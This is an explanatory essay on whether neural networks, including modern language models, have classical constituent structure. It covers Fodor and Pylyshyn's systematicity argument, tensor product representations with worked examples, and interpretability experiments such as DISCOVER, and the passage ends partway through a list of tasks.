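# Whether Interpretability Findings Show Classical Constituent Structure in Neural Networks

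## What is classical constituent structure, and why are neural networks said to lack it?

A representation has classical constituent structure when it is built from simpler representations that remain present in it as working parts. Written sentences have this structure. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" has also written "John", "loves" and "Mary", and can rearrange the same words into "Mary loves John", which means something else. Classical theories in cognitive science hold that thoughts are structured in the same way. On such a theory, the thought that John loves Mary is a physical state of the thinker, and it contains a reusable state that stands for John.

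Artificial neural networks compute by passing numbers through weighted connections, and they do not obviously contain classical constituents. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that they don't, and that a network that did would just be another way of building a symbol-processing machine. For a long time there were no networks that handled language well to check this against. Now there are, and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) can examine them. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a survey of the debate, asks whether modern deep networks have achieved genuine compositionality by non-classical means. Compositionality means that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together.

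### Parts that are really there

Philosophers often use capitals to distinguish a mental representation, such as JOHN LOVES MARY, from the English sentence "John loves Mary." The constituents of JOHN LOVES MARY are the parts that are themselves representations, such as JOHN. In "John ran and Mary jumped," an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, "John ran" is a constituent but "ran and Mary" is not, because it has no meaning of its own.

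A system *tokens* a representation when the representation is present in it at a given time as a physical state that can have effects. On the classical view, a system cannot token JOHN LOVES MARY without also tokening JOHN.

That claim is about the state rather than its subject matter, and the two are easily confused. A single signal flag on a ship can carry the complex message "I require medical assistance", even though no part of the flag means "medical". Almost everyone agrees that when a person believes that P and Q, what they believe has parts. Fodor further claimed that the believing itself has parts, one of which is the same type of thing that is present when the person believes P alone.

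It matters whether the parts are there because operations can use them if they are. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two toy machines that both infer A from A&B ("A and B"). One is built to write down P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. The other is a small network in which exciting a node labeled "A&B" excites a connected node labeled "A".

From outside, the two do the same thing. But on the tape, the expression "A&B" literally contains an "A", and the machine works by finding what stands to the left of the "&" and copying it. A could be IT IS RAINING or JOHN LOVES MARY, or something with a lot of structure of its own. The same operation takes (A or B or C)&(D or E or F) to (A or B or C). A structure-sensitive operation like this one applies because of how the parts are arranged, whatever those parts mean.

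The network has no such operation. No part of its "A&B" node means A, and the ampersand appears only in the label, which is for human readers. Swapping all the labels leaves the network's transitions unchanged, whereas changing the symbols on the classical machine's tape changes what the machine does. To get from C&D to C, the network needs another pair of nodes and another connection, because the pair for A&B and A contributes nothing to that step.

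Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by these two features together, complex representations with constituents and operations that respond to the constituents' arrangement. They mean both literally, as constraints on the hardware. Suppose F is the mapping from expressions to physical states. Then it isn't enough for F to give each symbol its own state. There must also be some physical relation R such that, for any P and Q,

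F[P&Q] = R(F[P], F[Q]).

The expression (A&B)&C then requires R twice, once to join the states for A and B and once to join the result to the state for C. The relation must be the same both times, or functionally equivalent. These physical relations must also cause the system's behaviour, so a machine that stored structured expressions but whose behaviour did not depend on their structure would not count.

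### The argument from what minds can do

In the 1980s, the connectionists proposed to model the mind with networks, without structured symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against them, starting from some facts about thought that classical structure would explain.

One argument for classical constituent structure is productivity. People think only finitely many thoughts in a lifetime, but there seems to be no limit to the thoughts they could have. Anyone who can think about John's daughter can think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on until memory gives out. A finite creature can do this if it has a finite stock of symbols and rules for combining them that can be reapplied to their own output. Connectionists replied that the infinite capacity is an idealization. The leading connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed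 moved", which almost nobody can follow even though the grammar allows it. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that nesting alone can't explain the difficulty, because other sentences nest just as deeply and are easy to follow, like those in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which add one "that" clause after another. Still, they were willing to set productivity aside because they thought they had another argument with a weaker premise.

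That argument appeals to systematicity, which Kent Johnson's *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004) describes as roughly the idea that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate it by imagining someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. That person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has this kind of gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn would bet that animals don't either, so that an animal able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

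If the thoughts JOHN LOVES MARY and MARY LOVES JOHN consist of the same parts, combined by the same means, one would predict that a mind that can think one can think the other. If each thought is a node of its own, there is no reason to expect this, because a network can have one node without the other. A connectionist might build networks that always have both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn object that this stipulates the fact to be explained and leaves open what mechanism ensures that every mind can think both thoughts.

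Inference shows the same regularity, and this part of the argument depends most on structure-sensitive operations. People who can infer P from P&Q&R can also infer it from P&Q. In classical theory, one operation performs both inferences, so designing a classical mind with only one of these abilities would take some effort. According to the argument, a network of unstructured nodes could just as easily be built to simplify conjunctions with three or five members but not four, or to simplify only the premises it acquired on Tuesdays, as to make these inferences in the ordinary way.

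The premise about systematicity is hard to deny for simple cases like John and Mary, but it is awkward to state precisely, and Johnson concluded that careful definitions make it either trivial or false. The argument clearly establishes that systematicity needs explaining and that a list of unrelated nodes doesn't explain it. The step from there to classical constituents assumes there is no third option, and in 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly say that nobody had produced one.

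They did consider some candidates for constituent structure. Connectionists often pointed out that their representations were *distributed*, meaning that a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units. The parts of such a pattern are not necessarily constituents, because the individual units may not represent anything. Even when they do, as when a pattern for CUP includes a unit for "has a handle", that feature helps define CUP but is not part of it in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

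A more promising idea was to let units stand for a thing together with its role. The thought that John loves Mary then becomes the set {John-as-subject, loves, Mary-as-object}. Fodor and Pylyshyn raise three problems for this idea.

- Some subsets of such a set correspond to nothing. {John-as-subject, Mary-as-object} is a subset but not a constituent of anything.
- Sets lose track of who belongs with what. Put "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" together and the result is {John-as-subject, loves, Mary-as-object, Bill-as-subject, hates, Sally-as-object}, which is also the set for "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". The natural repair is to add finer features, such as being the subject of a loving of Mary. But then the number of primitive features approaches the number of sentences, and by one estimate that they quote, the well-formed English sentences of twenty words are about as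 numerous as the seconds in the history of the universe.
- John-as-subject and John-as-object are two unrelated primitives that happen to have similar names. So a system that has one need not have the other, and systematicity is a mystery again.

This last objection applies only to features that really are primitive. A code that produced John-as-subject from a reusable state for John and a reusable state for the subject role would escape it. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree, but they think anyone who adopted such a code would have become a classicist.

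The dilemma is therefore that a network either lacks representations with constituents and operations sensitive to them, in which case it fails as an account of systematic thought, or has them, in which case it merely implements a classical system. Implementation is the relation between a symbol system and the lower-level machinery that carries out its steps. Nobody in the debate doubted that networks could implement symbol systems. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention the VAX, a computer of the period whose circuits are also a network of threshold elements passing excitation around, but which processes symbols at the level where it handles representations. They had no objection to networks in that role, but thought psychologists would learn about as much from studying them as from biophysics.

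Some positions fall between the two options. One could accept structured representations but insist that the processes operating on them are merely associative, which Fodor and Pylyshyn regard as a return to Hume, with Hume's problems. Or one could hold that networks handle only part of cognition, perhaps statistical inference. In the 1990s several connectionists challenged the "merely implements" option itself, arguing that a network could have structure of a non-classical kind. The 1988 paper does not address whether a network that only approximates a symbol system should count as implementing one.

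### Five requirements

This argument was about what networks could be in principle. Applying it to a trained network requires conditions that the network could meet or fail. The following five conditions follow from the argument, and a system could meet only some of them.

1. *Whenever the system tokens the whole, it tokens the parts.* Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made this explicit in 1990, in a passage that Murat Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), quotes: one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". The worry behind it is about causes. If JOHN isn't there, it can't make anything happen, and no operation can be sensitive to it. This is also the most disputed of the five. Aydede points out that Fodor and McLaughlin treat it as obvious and hardly argue for it, and he thinks that it concerns implementation and has no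 place in the definition of a classical system.

2. *The same part makes the same contribution in different positions.* JOHN has to stand for John whether he does the loving or receives it. Connectionists such as Paul Smolensky doubted that their representations worked like this, and suggested that a symbol's meanings in different contexts bear only a family resemblance to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" means something a little different each time, it's hard to see why the conclusion should follow. They do leave some slack, since they ask only for *approximately* the same contribution and accept that idioms like "kick the bucket" are exceptions. How much variation is too much, they don't say.

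3. *Operations respond to structure and not to content.* Whatever takes A&B to A should do so for any A and B, including ones that never came up in training. It is the content of the fillers, A and B, that must not matter. Philosophers disagree about whether the meaning of "and" itself plays a part in the process, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they agree that the meanings of the conjuncts don't. Nor does the requirement say that the rule must be written down somewhere in the system. A classical machine can have its entire program wired in. What it can't do without is explicit symbols for the program to work on.

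4. *Structures can nest.* A whole must be able to serve as a part, as JOHN LOVES MARY does in BILL THINKS THAT JOHN LOVES MARY, and the operations that work on simple parts should work on complex ones. People lose track after a few levels of some constructions, so it would be unfair to fail a network merely because it does too. The question is whether a limit comes from running out of resources, as when a machine runs out of tape, or from the lack of any general method.

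5. *Systematicity follows from the design and is not an accident of training.* It is possible to train a network to handle "John loves Mary" and also "Mary loves John". It is equally possible to train one that handles only the first, and this is why, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, systematicity in a network may be "no more than a lucky accident".

Fodor and McLaughlin asked that systematicity follow from a theory as a matter of natural law, but in this strongest form neither classical nor connectionist theories meet the requirement. As Kenneth Aizawa and others pointed out, one can write a classical program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John", since the result depends on which rules the programmer puts in. A fairer requirement is that something identifiable in the system, such as one shared mechanism for all subjects and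 objects, makes the one ability bring the other with it. For a trained network, "design" could mean either the architecture that the engineers chose or the mechanism that training produced, and a network could satisfy the requirement through its mechanism but not through its architecture.

### What is inside a network, and how to examine it

A network consists of units joined by connections, each with a number attached, its weight. At any moment each unit has an activation, also a number. To compute it, the unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

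aᵢ = f(wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + … + wᵢₙaₙ).

Units are usually arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. The activations of one layer form a vector, which is a list of numbers. When people say that a network represents something, they usually mean that a certain vector, or a certain direction in the space of possible vectors, corresponds to it. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them slightly to reduce the error in the output.

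Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (the term has nothing to do with tokening a representation), and keeps one vector for each. This running vector is known as the residual stream. A layer reads from it and adds its own result back in, so that

new vector = old vector + what the layer computed.

Each layer's contribution is added to the same list of numbers, and none gets a separate slot, so it is unclear at first sight what would count as a part.

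Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. At every position, a head computes a query vector and a key vector. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at that position and at each earlier one (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results). It then turns these scores into proportions that sum to one and copies over a blend of information from those positions in those proportions. Suppose the text is "John loves Mary. The person who is loved is". A head's query at the final word might match its key at "Mary", and the head would then bring information about Mary to the final position, where the model produces the next word. Each layer also contains a block of ordinary units that works on every position separately.

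The simplest tool for finding JOHN in a network is a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that a researcher trains on the network's internal vectors. For example, the researcher could collect the vectors that a model produces for a few thousand sentences of the form "X loves Y" and train a probe to name Y. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain information about who is loved, but the network doesn't necessarily use it.

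To find out whether a network uses an internal state, researchers change that state and check whether the output changes. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and replace a state in one run with the corresponding state from the other. Suppose the inputs are "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sue". The researchers save the vector at "Sue" from a middle layer, run the model on "John loves Mary" with that vector in place of the one at "Mary", and ask who is loved. If the answer changes from Mary to Sue, the vector affected it. But the vector may have carried more than the name of the person loved, so they also ask who does the loving. The answer should still be John. If it is Bill, the vector carried information about the whole sentence.

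The researcher hopes to find a simple algorithm with two variables, LOVER and LOVED, either of which can change without the other. If intervening on the network's states has the same effects as intervening on those variables, over many sentence pairs, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The same method can test some of the five requirements more directly. For instance, to test whether a part makes the same contribution in different positions, a researcher could take the state for Sue from "Sue loves Bill", where she is the lover, substitute it for the state for Mary in "John loves Mary", and see whether the model now treats Sue as the one John loves.

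## Can a vector have constituents?

Suppose a network has one vector for John and another for Mary. The obvious way to combine them into a single state is to add them. If John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), the sum is (4, 3) in either order, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get the same code. Interpretability researchers often describe a network's state as a sum of vectors, one for each feature that is present. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) points out that such a sum can't distinguish a duck perched on a capybara from a capybara perched on a duck.

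If a network used unrelated vectors for John-as-agent (the one who loves) and John-as-patient (the one somebody loves), those vectors would be the kind of primitives that Fodor and Pylyshyn complained about. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) add the practical objection that a language model would have to learn an independent vector for every combination of a word and a position. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a better code, which computes John-as-agent from reusable vectors for John and for the agent role.

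### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky's tensor product representation, or TPR, describes a structure as a set of fillers in roles. A filler is an element such as John, and its role is the position it occupies. Each has a vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a matrix, written f ⊗ r. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

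Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (1, 1). For John as agent, the first row of the matrix is the first entry of John's vector times the role, 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0). The second row is the second entry times the role, 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). For Mary as patient, the rows are 3 × (1, 1) = (3, 3) and 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). Adding the two matrices gives the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), and that is the code for "John loves Mary". (The verb would need a third role, and role vectors with at least three entries, so the example leaves it out.)

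Getting John back takes one more multiplication. Multiply the matrix by (1, −1), which means taking the dot product of each row with (1, −1). The first row gives 4 − 3 = 1 and the second gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is John. Multiplying by (0, 1) instead gives (3, 1), which is Mary. This step is *unbinding*, and it gives the right answers for the reversed sentence too:

| | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
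|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the names | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| TPR, first row | (4, 3) | (4, 1) |
| TPR, second row | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| TPR times (1, −1): the agent | (1, 2), John | (3, 1), Mary |
| TPR times (0, 1): the patient | (3, 1), Mary | (1, 2), John |

To see why this works, note that for any vector u,

(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ)u = Σ fᵢ(rᵢ · u).

The dot product of (1, −1) with the agent role is 1, and with the patient role it is 0, so (1, −1) recovers John's vector unchanged and eliminates Mary's. The same (1, −1) recovers the agent of any sentence in this code, even if that agent has never come up before.

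Exact unbinding is possible for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the patient role were (2, 0), twice the agent role, then any u that gave 1 for the agent would give 2 for the patient, and unbinding the agent would return John plus twice Mary. Vectors with n entries allow at most n independent roles, so a network with many positions and few dimensions will have some interference. This interference may not matter much, because McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which unbinding remained highly accurate without independence, and a system with a limited vocabulary can pick the known filler closest to the garbled one.

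TPRs can also nest, because a finished matrix can serve as a filler. As Aydede describes, one can first build "loves Mary" and then bind the result to a predicate role. But each level of nesting multiplies the number of entries by the length of a role vector.

Several other codes bind vectors without making them longer. The best known are Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, which bind by circular convolution. This amounts to adding up the entries of f ⊗ r along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges, so the result is only as long as f. For the matrix above, the diagonals give 4 + 1 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6, so "John loves Mary" becomes (5, 6), while "Mary loves John" becomes (6, 4). The two sentences still get different vectors, but two numbers can't hold all the information that four did. Practical versions use vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries. Unbinding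 returns a noisy filler, which is then matched to the nearest known one. Other codes multiply filler and role entry by entry, or give each role a matrix of its own and represent the pair (x, y) as Ax + By.

These codes are all special cases of a TPR followed by a linear transformation,

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where W is a matrix and b a fixed vector. In each of them, every entry of the bound vector is a weighted sum of products, and each product takes one entry from the filler and one from the role. The tensor product lists all such products, so a suitable W can add up the right ones. (Some variants then round the result, which no linear step can do.) McCoy and colleagues use this general form when they look for TPRs in trained networks, and it means that arguments about whether TPRs have constituents carry over to most of the alternatives.

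### Are the parts there?

Mary's vector appears as the second column of the matrix for "John loves Mary", but only because the second entry of the role vector happens to be 0 for the agent and 1 for the patient. John's vector, (1, 2), does not appear as any row or column.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1990) thought this settled the matter. According to Aydede, they were willing to grant that TPRs have constituent structure "in an extended sense", but not the kind that could explain systematic inference. Like the signal flag, a vector might represent a structured thing without having that structure itself. Fodor and McLaughlin wrote that it would be "a miracle" if the vector's effects depended on constituents that aren't there.

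Tim van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) had already drawn the distinction this objection depends on, and he developed it further in 1990. A code is *concatenative* if every token of a whole literally contains tokens of its constituents, as "P&Q" contains a "P". It is *functional* if there are general, effective and reliable procedures for building wholes from parts and recovering the parts, whether or not the wholes contain tokens of them. His example is Gödel numbering, which codes logical formulas as integers. If "not" is coded as 3 and "P" as 5, then "not P" is 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factoring 1944 gives back the exponents 3 and 5, but van Gelder observes that no part of the numeral has the flat top that all 5s have, so it doesn't contain a 5.

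Van Gelder put TPRs in the functional class and concluded that they are compositional without being classical. Classical theorists had always said that symbols are physical things standing in physical relations, which requires the symbols to be present. A TPR satisfies the 1988 paper's condition F[P&Q] = R(F[P], F[Q]) if R can be any arithmetical function of the two states, but not if R has to relate two states that exist at the same time, which seems to be what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. In *Compositionality Without Classical Constituency* (2022), Raphaël Millière makes much the same distinction for modern networks, between tokening the parts along with the whole and deriving the whole from the parts by a function.

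Aydede starts from the same facts and reaches the opposite conclusion. Propositional logic requires only that different combinations yield different expressions and that one can recover the parts of each. A notation can do this by writing symbols side by side or by multiplying numbers, and the arguments from productivity and systematicity don't depend on which method it uses. So Aydede thinks a network that really had combinatorial representations and structure-sensitive operations would be a new and interesting kind of language of thought, not an alternative to one. He and van Gelder could agree about everything inside a network and still disagree about whether it was classical.

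The worked example gives some reason to side with Aydede here. If the roles are changed to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix for "John loves Mary" has the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1). These are the vectors for John and Mary side by side, and even Fodor and McLaughlin ought to accept that both are there. Adding the second column to the first gives the earlier matrix, and subtracting it again reverses the change. A layer of a network computes weighted sums, so any layer that can use one matrix could use the other, given different weights. McCoy and colleagues make the same point about stretching and rotating a vector space, which hides its structure from people but is easy for a network to undo. If one of these two systems meets a strict tokening requirement and the other doesn't, it is hard to see how the requirement could track anything that matters to cognition. The equivalence holds only if the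 roles are independent. Otherwise the parts interfere with one another, which symbols in separate slots don't do, and the difference between the codes can then show up in behaviour.

Another question is whether the summand John ⊗ agent, as opposed to John's own vector, is present in the sum. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini 1996) describes Smolensky's network as taking in a filler and a role and adding their product to whatever it has already stored. The network may therefore token John ⊗ agent for a moment, but once it adds Mary ⊗ patient, only the total remains. Other summands would have produced the same total. For example, binding (4, 3) to the role (1, 0) and Mary to the role (0, 1) also gives the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1).

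Fodor and McLaughlin counted this lack of a unique decomposition against TPRs. Guarini replies that one could equally well cut the string "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical system divides it properly because its designer wired it to treat spaces as boundaries, and a designer can likewise wire a network to use particular roles. That seems right, but it means one can't tell whether a summand is a part by inspecting the vector alone, because the answer depends on the rest of the system. Two notes played together add up to a single air pressure at the eardrum at any moment. Hardly anyone would deny that both notes are there, but in that case two strings produce them and an ear can tell them apart. A superposed summand has a comparable claim to be present if one mechanism in the system adds it separately and another responds to it separately.

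### Operating on the whole at once

One answer to the charge of miracles is that a network can extract the parts by unbinding and then work on them. In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), the philosopher David Chalmers objected that if every operation has to begin by taking the representation apart, the network is going through the steps of a classical system and is just an implementation of one. He wanted a network that operated on the combined code directly.

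Chalmers used a recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, a type of network invented by Jordan Pollack. It had 39 input units, 13 middle units and 39 output units, and he trained it to reproduce its input, which held three items of 13 units each. Since the input had to pass through the 13 middle units, their activations became a compressed code for all three items, which the second half of the network could decode. The code was as long as a single item, so it could serve as one of the three input items when the network encoded a larger structure.

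The subject, verb and object each had five possible fillers, which gave 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and 125 matching passives such as "Michael is loved by John". The RAAM learned to encode and decode all 250. Chalmers then trained a separate network to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive, using 75 pairs. He tested it on the 50 remaining active sentences, and every output decoded to the correct passive. Going from passive to active worked equally well.

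So a code without visible parts can support an operation that depends on how the parts are arranged. It is less clear how general the operation was, because the RAAM had already learned to encode the test sentences, whose words came from the same five fillers per slot. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* notes that Chalmers's RAAM generalized only to a limited extent when trained on a sample of the sentences. The paper attributes this to how he coded the words, and it reports 100% generalization on his original sentences with different word codes.

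Lars Niklasson and van Gelder tried something harder in 1994. They trained a network on a similar kind of code to turn formulas like "if P then Q" into "not P or Q", and it succeeded with a symbol that had not appeared in training. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, reports Robert Hadley's objections, including that the new symbol's code happened to fall between the codes for familiar ones. Phillips thinks the problem is more general. If a network handles new fillers only because their codes resemble old ones, it should fail on a sentence like "John painted the chair mango". People who have only thought of mangoes as fruit can still say what colour the chair is. Phillips concludes that connectionists need models that represent relations independently of what fills them, and gives tensor-based models as an example.

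It is also uncertain whether Chalmers's network worked without extracting anything. No stage had to produce the original 13-unit code for John, but the hidden layer could have extracted the subject's identity in some other format. Finding out would require examining that layer.

TPRs allow a cleaner demonstration, because one can do it by hand. The matrix for "John loves Mary" has columns (4, 3) and (3, 1). Keeping the first column and replacing the second with the first minus the second, which is (1, 2), gives a matrix with rows (4, 1) and (3, 2). The table above shows that this is "Mary loves John". The same operation works for any two fillers. A sceptic could call this extraction, because the new second column is John's vector. But with the roles (1, 1) and (1, 2), the swap can be made without producing either filler's vector. The columns for "John loves Mary" are then (4, 3) and (7, 4),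 and the operation keeps the first and replaces the second with three times the first minus the second, which is (5, 5). So whatever one makes of RAAMs, Fodor and McLaughlin were wrong if they meant that no operation could respond to the arrangement of the parts unless the parts were separately there.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, offers an explanation of how Fodor and Pylyshyn overlooked this. They assumed that nothing important would change if each labeled node in their toy network were a pattern over many units. But a node has a fixed location, whereas the pattern that John contributes to a TPR depends on his role. It has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) when he is the agent, and (1, 1) and (2, 2) when he is the patient, although the same vector for John is used in both.

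### What a part has to do to be a cause

Being able to recover a part doesn't make it a constituent. Suppose somebody numbers the sentences in a list, and "John loves Mary" is number 17. Anyone who has the list can get from 17 to John, but John is not a constituent of 17. The recovery depends on the list, and each new sentence needs a new entry. Unbinding is much better because one fixed procedure works for all fillers, but an outside observer might be the only one who does it. If nothing in the system responds to the agent of the sentence, the fact that we could recover the agent using (1, −1) doesn't explain any of the system's behaviour.

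Aydede's account of structure sensitivity adds the requirement that the state's physical properties encode both its overall form and the identity of its constituents, and that those same properties drive the processing. Writing symbols side by side guarantees that the information is available. Aydede was unsure whether vectors could do as well with long and varied structures, and he left that as an empirical question. A simple TPR does make the information available, because a unit with weights of 1 and −1 on the two entries of a row computes that row's contribution to the agent as an ordinary weighted sum.

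The next test is to change the part and keep everything else the same. Suppose Bill is (2, 5). Adding (Bill − John) ⊗ agent to the original matrix puts him in John's place and changes the rows to (5, 3) and (6, 1). Unbinding now gives Bill as the agent and still gives Mary as the patient. If the system then behaves as it should when Bill loves Mary, and the same holds for many other fillers and sentences, the identity of the agent affects what the system does. The whole state of a classical machine also causes its next step, yet people give the "A" on the tape credit because changing it changes the result in a specific way. It would be odd to hold the vector to a higher standard by insisting, as Fodor and McLaughlin could, that the whole matrix did the causing.

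Smolensky's own reply conceded more. As Guarini reports it, networks with distributed representations and nonlinear units have a *split-level* architecture. The exact laws of such a network concern individual units, and a description in terms of representations like JOHN is incomplete and less precise. Constituents can therefore help to explain what the network does even though they don't appear in its exact laws. Fodor and McLaughlin answered that chemistry is legitimate even though physics is more precise. Guarini thinks this misses the point, because a classical program on flawless hardware can be described completely in terms of its symbols and a split-level network on equally flawless hardware cannot. Smolensky's reply applies only where nonlinear units or interference between roles make the description in terms of constituents approximate. It doesn't apply to the worked example, where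 everything is linear and the description in terms of John, Mary and their roles is exact. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor rejected a later version of Smolensky's solution, in which the vectors encode classical trees.

Even if vectors can do everything described so far, Fodor and McLaughlin still demand that systematicity be a matter of law. One can wire a network to represent *aRb* if and only if it represents *bRa*, but one can just as well replace *bRa* with *zSq* or, they suggest, *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini answers that this is true of networks in general but not of TPRs. Once a system has vectors for John, Mary and the two roles, and combines them by multiplying and adding, it can represent "Mary loves John" as soon as it can represent "John loves Mary". That is a good answer for a network designed to use TPRs. Nobody designs the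 fillers and roles of a language model, so whether Guarini's answer applies to one depends on whether training produced reusable vectors for words and roles or a separate vector for every combination.

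## Do trained networks encode structures as fillers bound to roles?

McCoy and colleagues use a method they call DISCOVER to test whether ordinary training produces reusable vectors for words and roles. The method fits an equation, a TPR, to a trained network's vectors, then replaces those vectors with the TPR's approximations to see whether the network still works.

Their simplest case is a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and updates a single vector after each one. The network reverses lists of up to six letters, so Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its encoder turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector alone. The researchers trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every list in a test set of new lists. The vector must therefore record which letters were in the list and in what order. DISCOVER uses four steps to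 test a guess about how the vector records this.

1. *Choose a role scheme.* The fillers are the letters, and the researcher decides what counts as a position. In Q M Z C, the letter M is second from the left and third from the right. A "bidirectional" scheme combines both facts into a single role. A scheme called Wickelroles identifies M as the letter between Q and Z. As a control, a "bag-of-words" scheme gives every letter the same role, which throws away the order.
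2. *Fit a TPR.* Each letter and each role gets a vector, at first arbitrary, and the code for a list is W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. Training adjusts the vectors, W and b to bring this code as close as possible to the encoder's own vector for the same list.
3. *Feed the approximation back.* For new lists, the network's decoder receives the TPR's vector in place of the encoder's.
4. *See whether the behaviour survives.* The score is the proportion of lists for which the decoder still produces the whole answer correctly.

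With bidirectional roles, the score was at least 99.98% for every copy of the network, while the bag-of-words scheme failed. Counting positions from the right did nearly as well as bidirectional roles, but counting from the left did badly, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first.

The left-to-right failure also shows that a TPR can't fit just anything. If the roles are left-to-right positions, the fitted code has to obey equations such as

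TPR(Q M Z) − TPR(Q S) + TPR(V S) = TPR(V M Z),

and the same must hold for any other letters. An encoder can compute almost any function of its input, and most functions don't behave like this.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the procedure with four kinds of network on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. They modified the transformer so that its decoder had access only to the vector at the first position, because an ordinary transformer keeps a vector for each letter and may never need to pack several letters into one. Bidirectional roles worked in all 12 settings. The lowest mean score was 0.973, for the modified transformer on reversal, and the other eleven were above 0.99. Wickelroles did worse in every setting even though that scheme has 729 roles to adjust and the bidirectional one has 21, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.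 The bag-of-words scheme did fairly well when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on their original order. This suggests that networks encode order mainly when the task requires it.

McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Paul Smolensky introduced the method in 2019 for recurrent networks and for models that turn sentences into single vectors. In 2020 a team led by Paul Soulos applied it to recurrent networks that translate simple commands into sequences of actions. They also developed a version that finds its own role scheme, and a way to edit the network's vectors using the fitted TPR. The 2026 work extends all this to large language models.

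### Sentences in language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the final period, the first position at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They studied seven models with public weights, from GPT-2-XL (2019) to more recent ones such as Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. The models have no component that turns this vector back into a sentence, so the researchers trained a separate decoder to do that.

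The decoders recovered every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", from every layer the researchers tried. They typically recovered more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% of sentences with more varied grammar. An output with even one wrong word counted as a failure. The researchers then gave the decoders TPR imitations of the vectors. When the imitations used the roles subject, verb and object, the decoders recovered every simple sentence from them.

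The more varied sentences allowed the researchers to compare the bidirectional scheme, which only counts words from each end, with one that assigns each word its place in the grammatical tree, such as "adjective modifying the subject". The bidirectional scheme consistently did better. To test whether this was because their decoder had to write the words out in order, the researchers trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis instead, and the bidirectional scheme still did better. At the period, these models seem to encode something closer to a numbered list of words than to a parsed sentence. This is not quite the structure Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, because being the first word is different from being the one who loves, even though John is both in "John loves Mary".

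Strangely, the decoder often did better on the imitations than on the language model's own vectors. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, it recovered 0.71 of the varied sentences from the model's vectors and 0.96 from the bidirectional TPR, although it was trained only on the model's vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's code is a noisy version of the ideal one, which fits their limitivist view that networks only approximate symbol systems. But DISCOVER computes the TPR's vector from the words of the sentence, so the TPR includes any word that the model's vector has lost. The higher score therefore can't show that the model's vectors contain a complete code obscured by noise. Still, the decoder learned from those vectors alone a method that also works on a pure TPR, which would be hard to explain if the model's vectors were nothing like one.

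### Running a model on the imitation

The decoder in these experiments was the researchers' own, so they leave open whether the language model uses the structure. To test this, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks and replaced its own internal vectors while it worked. The tasks were

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms
- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning active sentences into passives
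- putting past-tense sentences into the present
- turning statements into questions.

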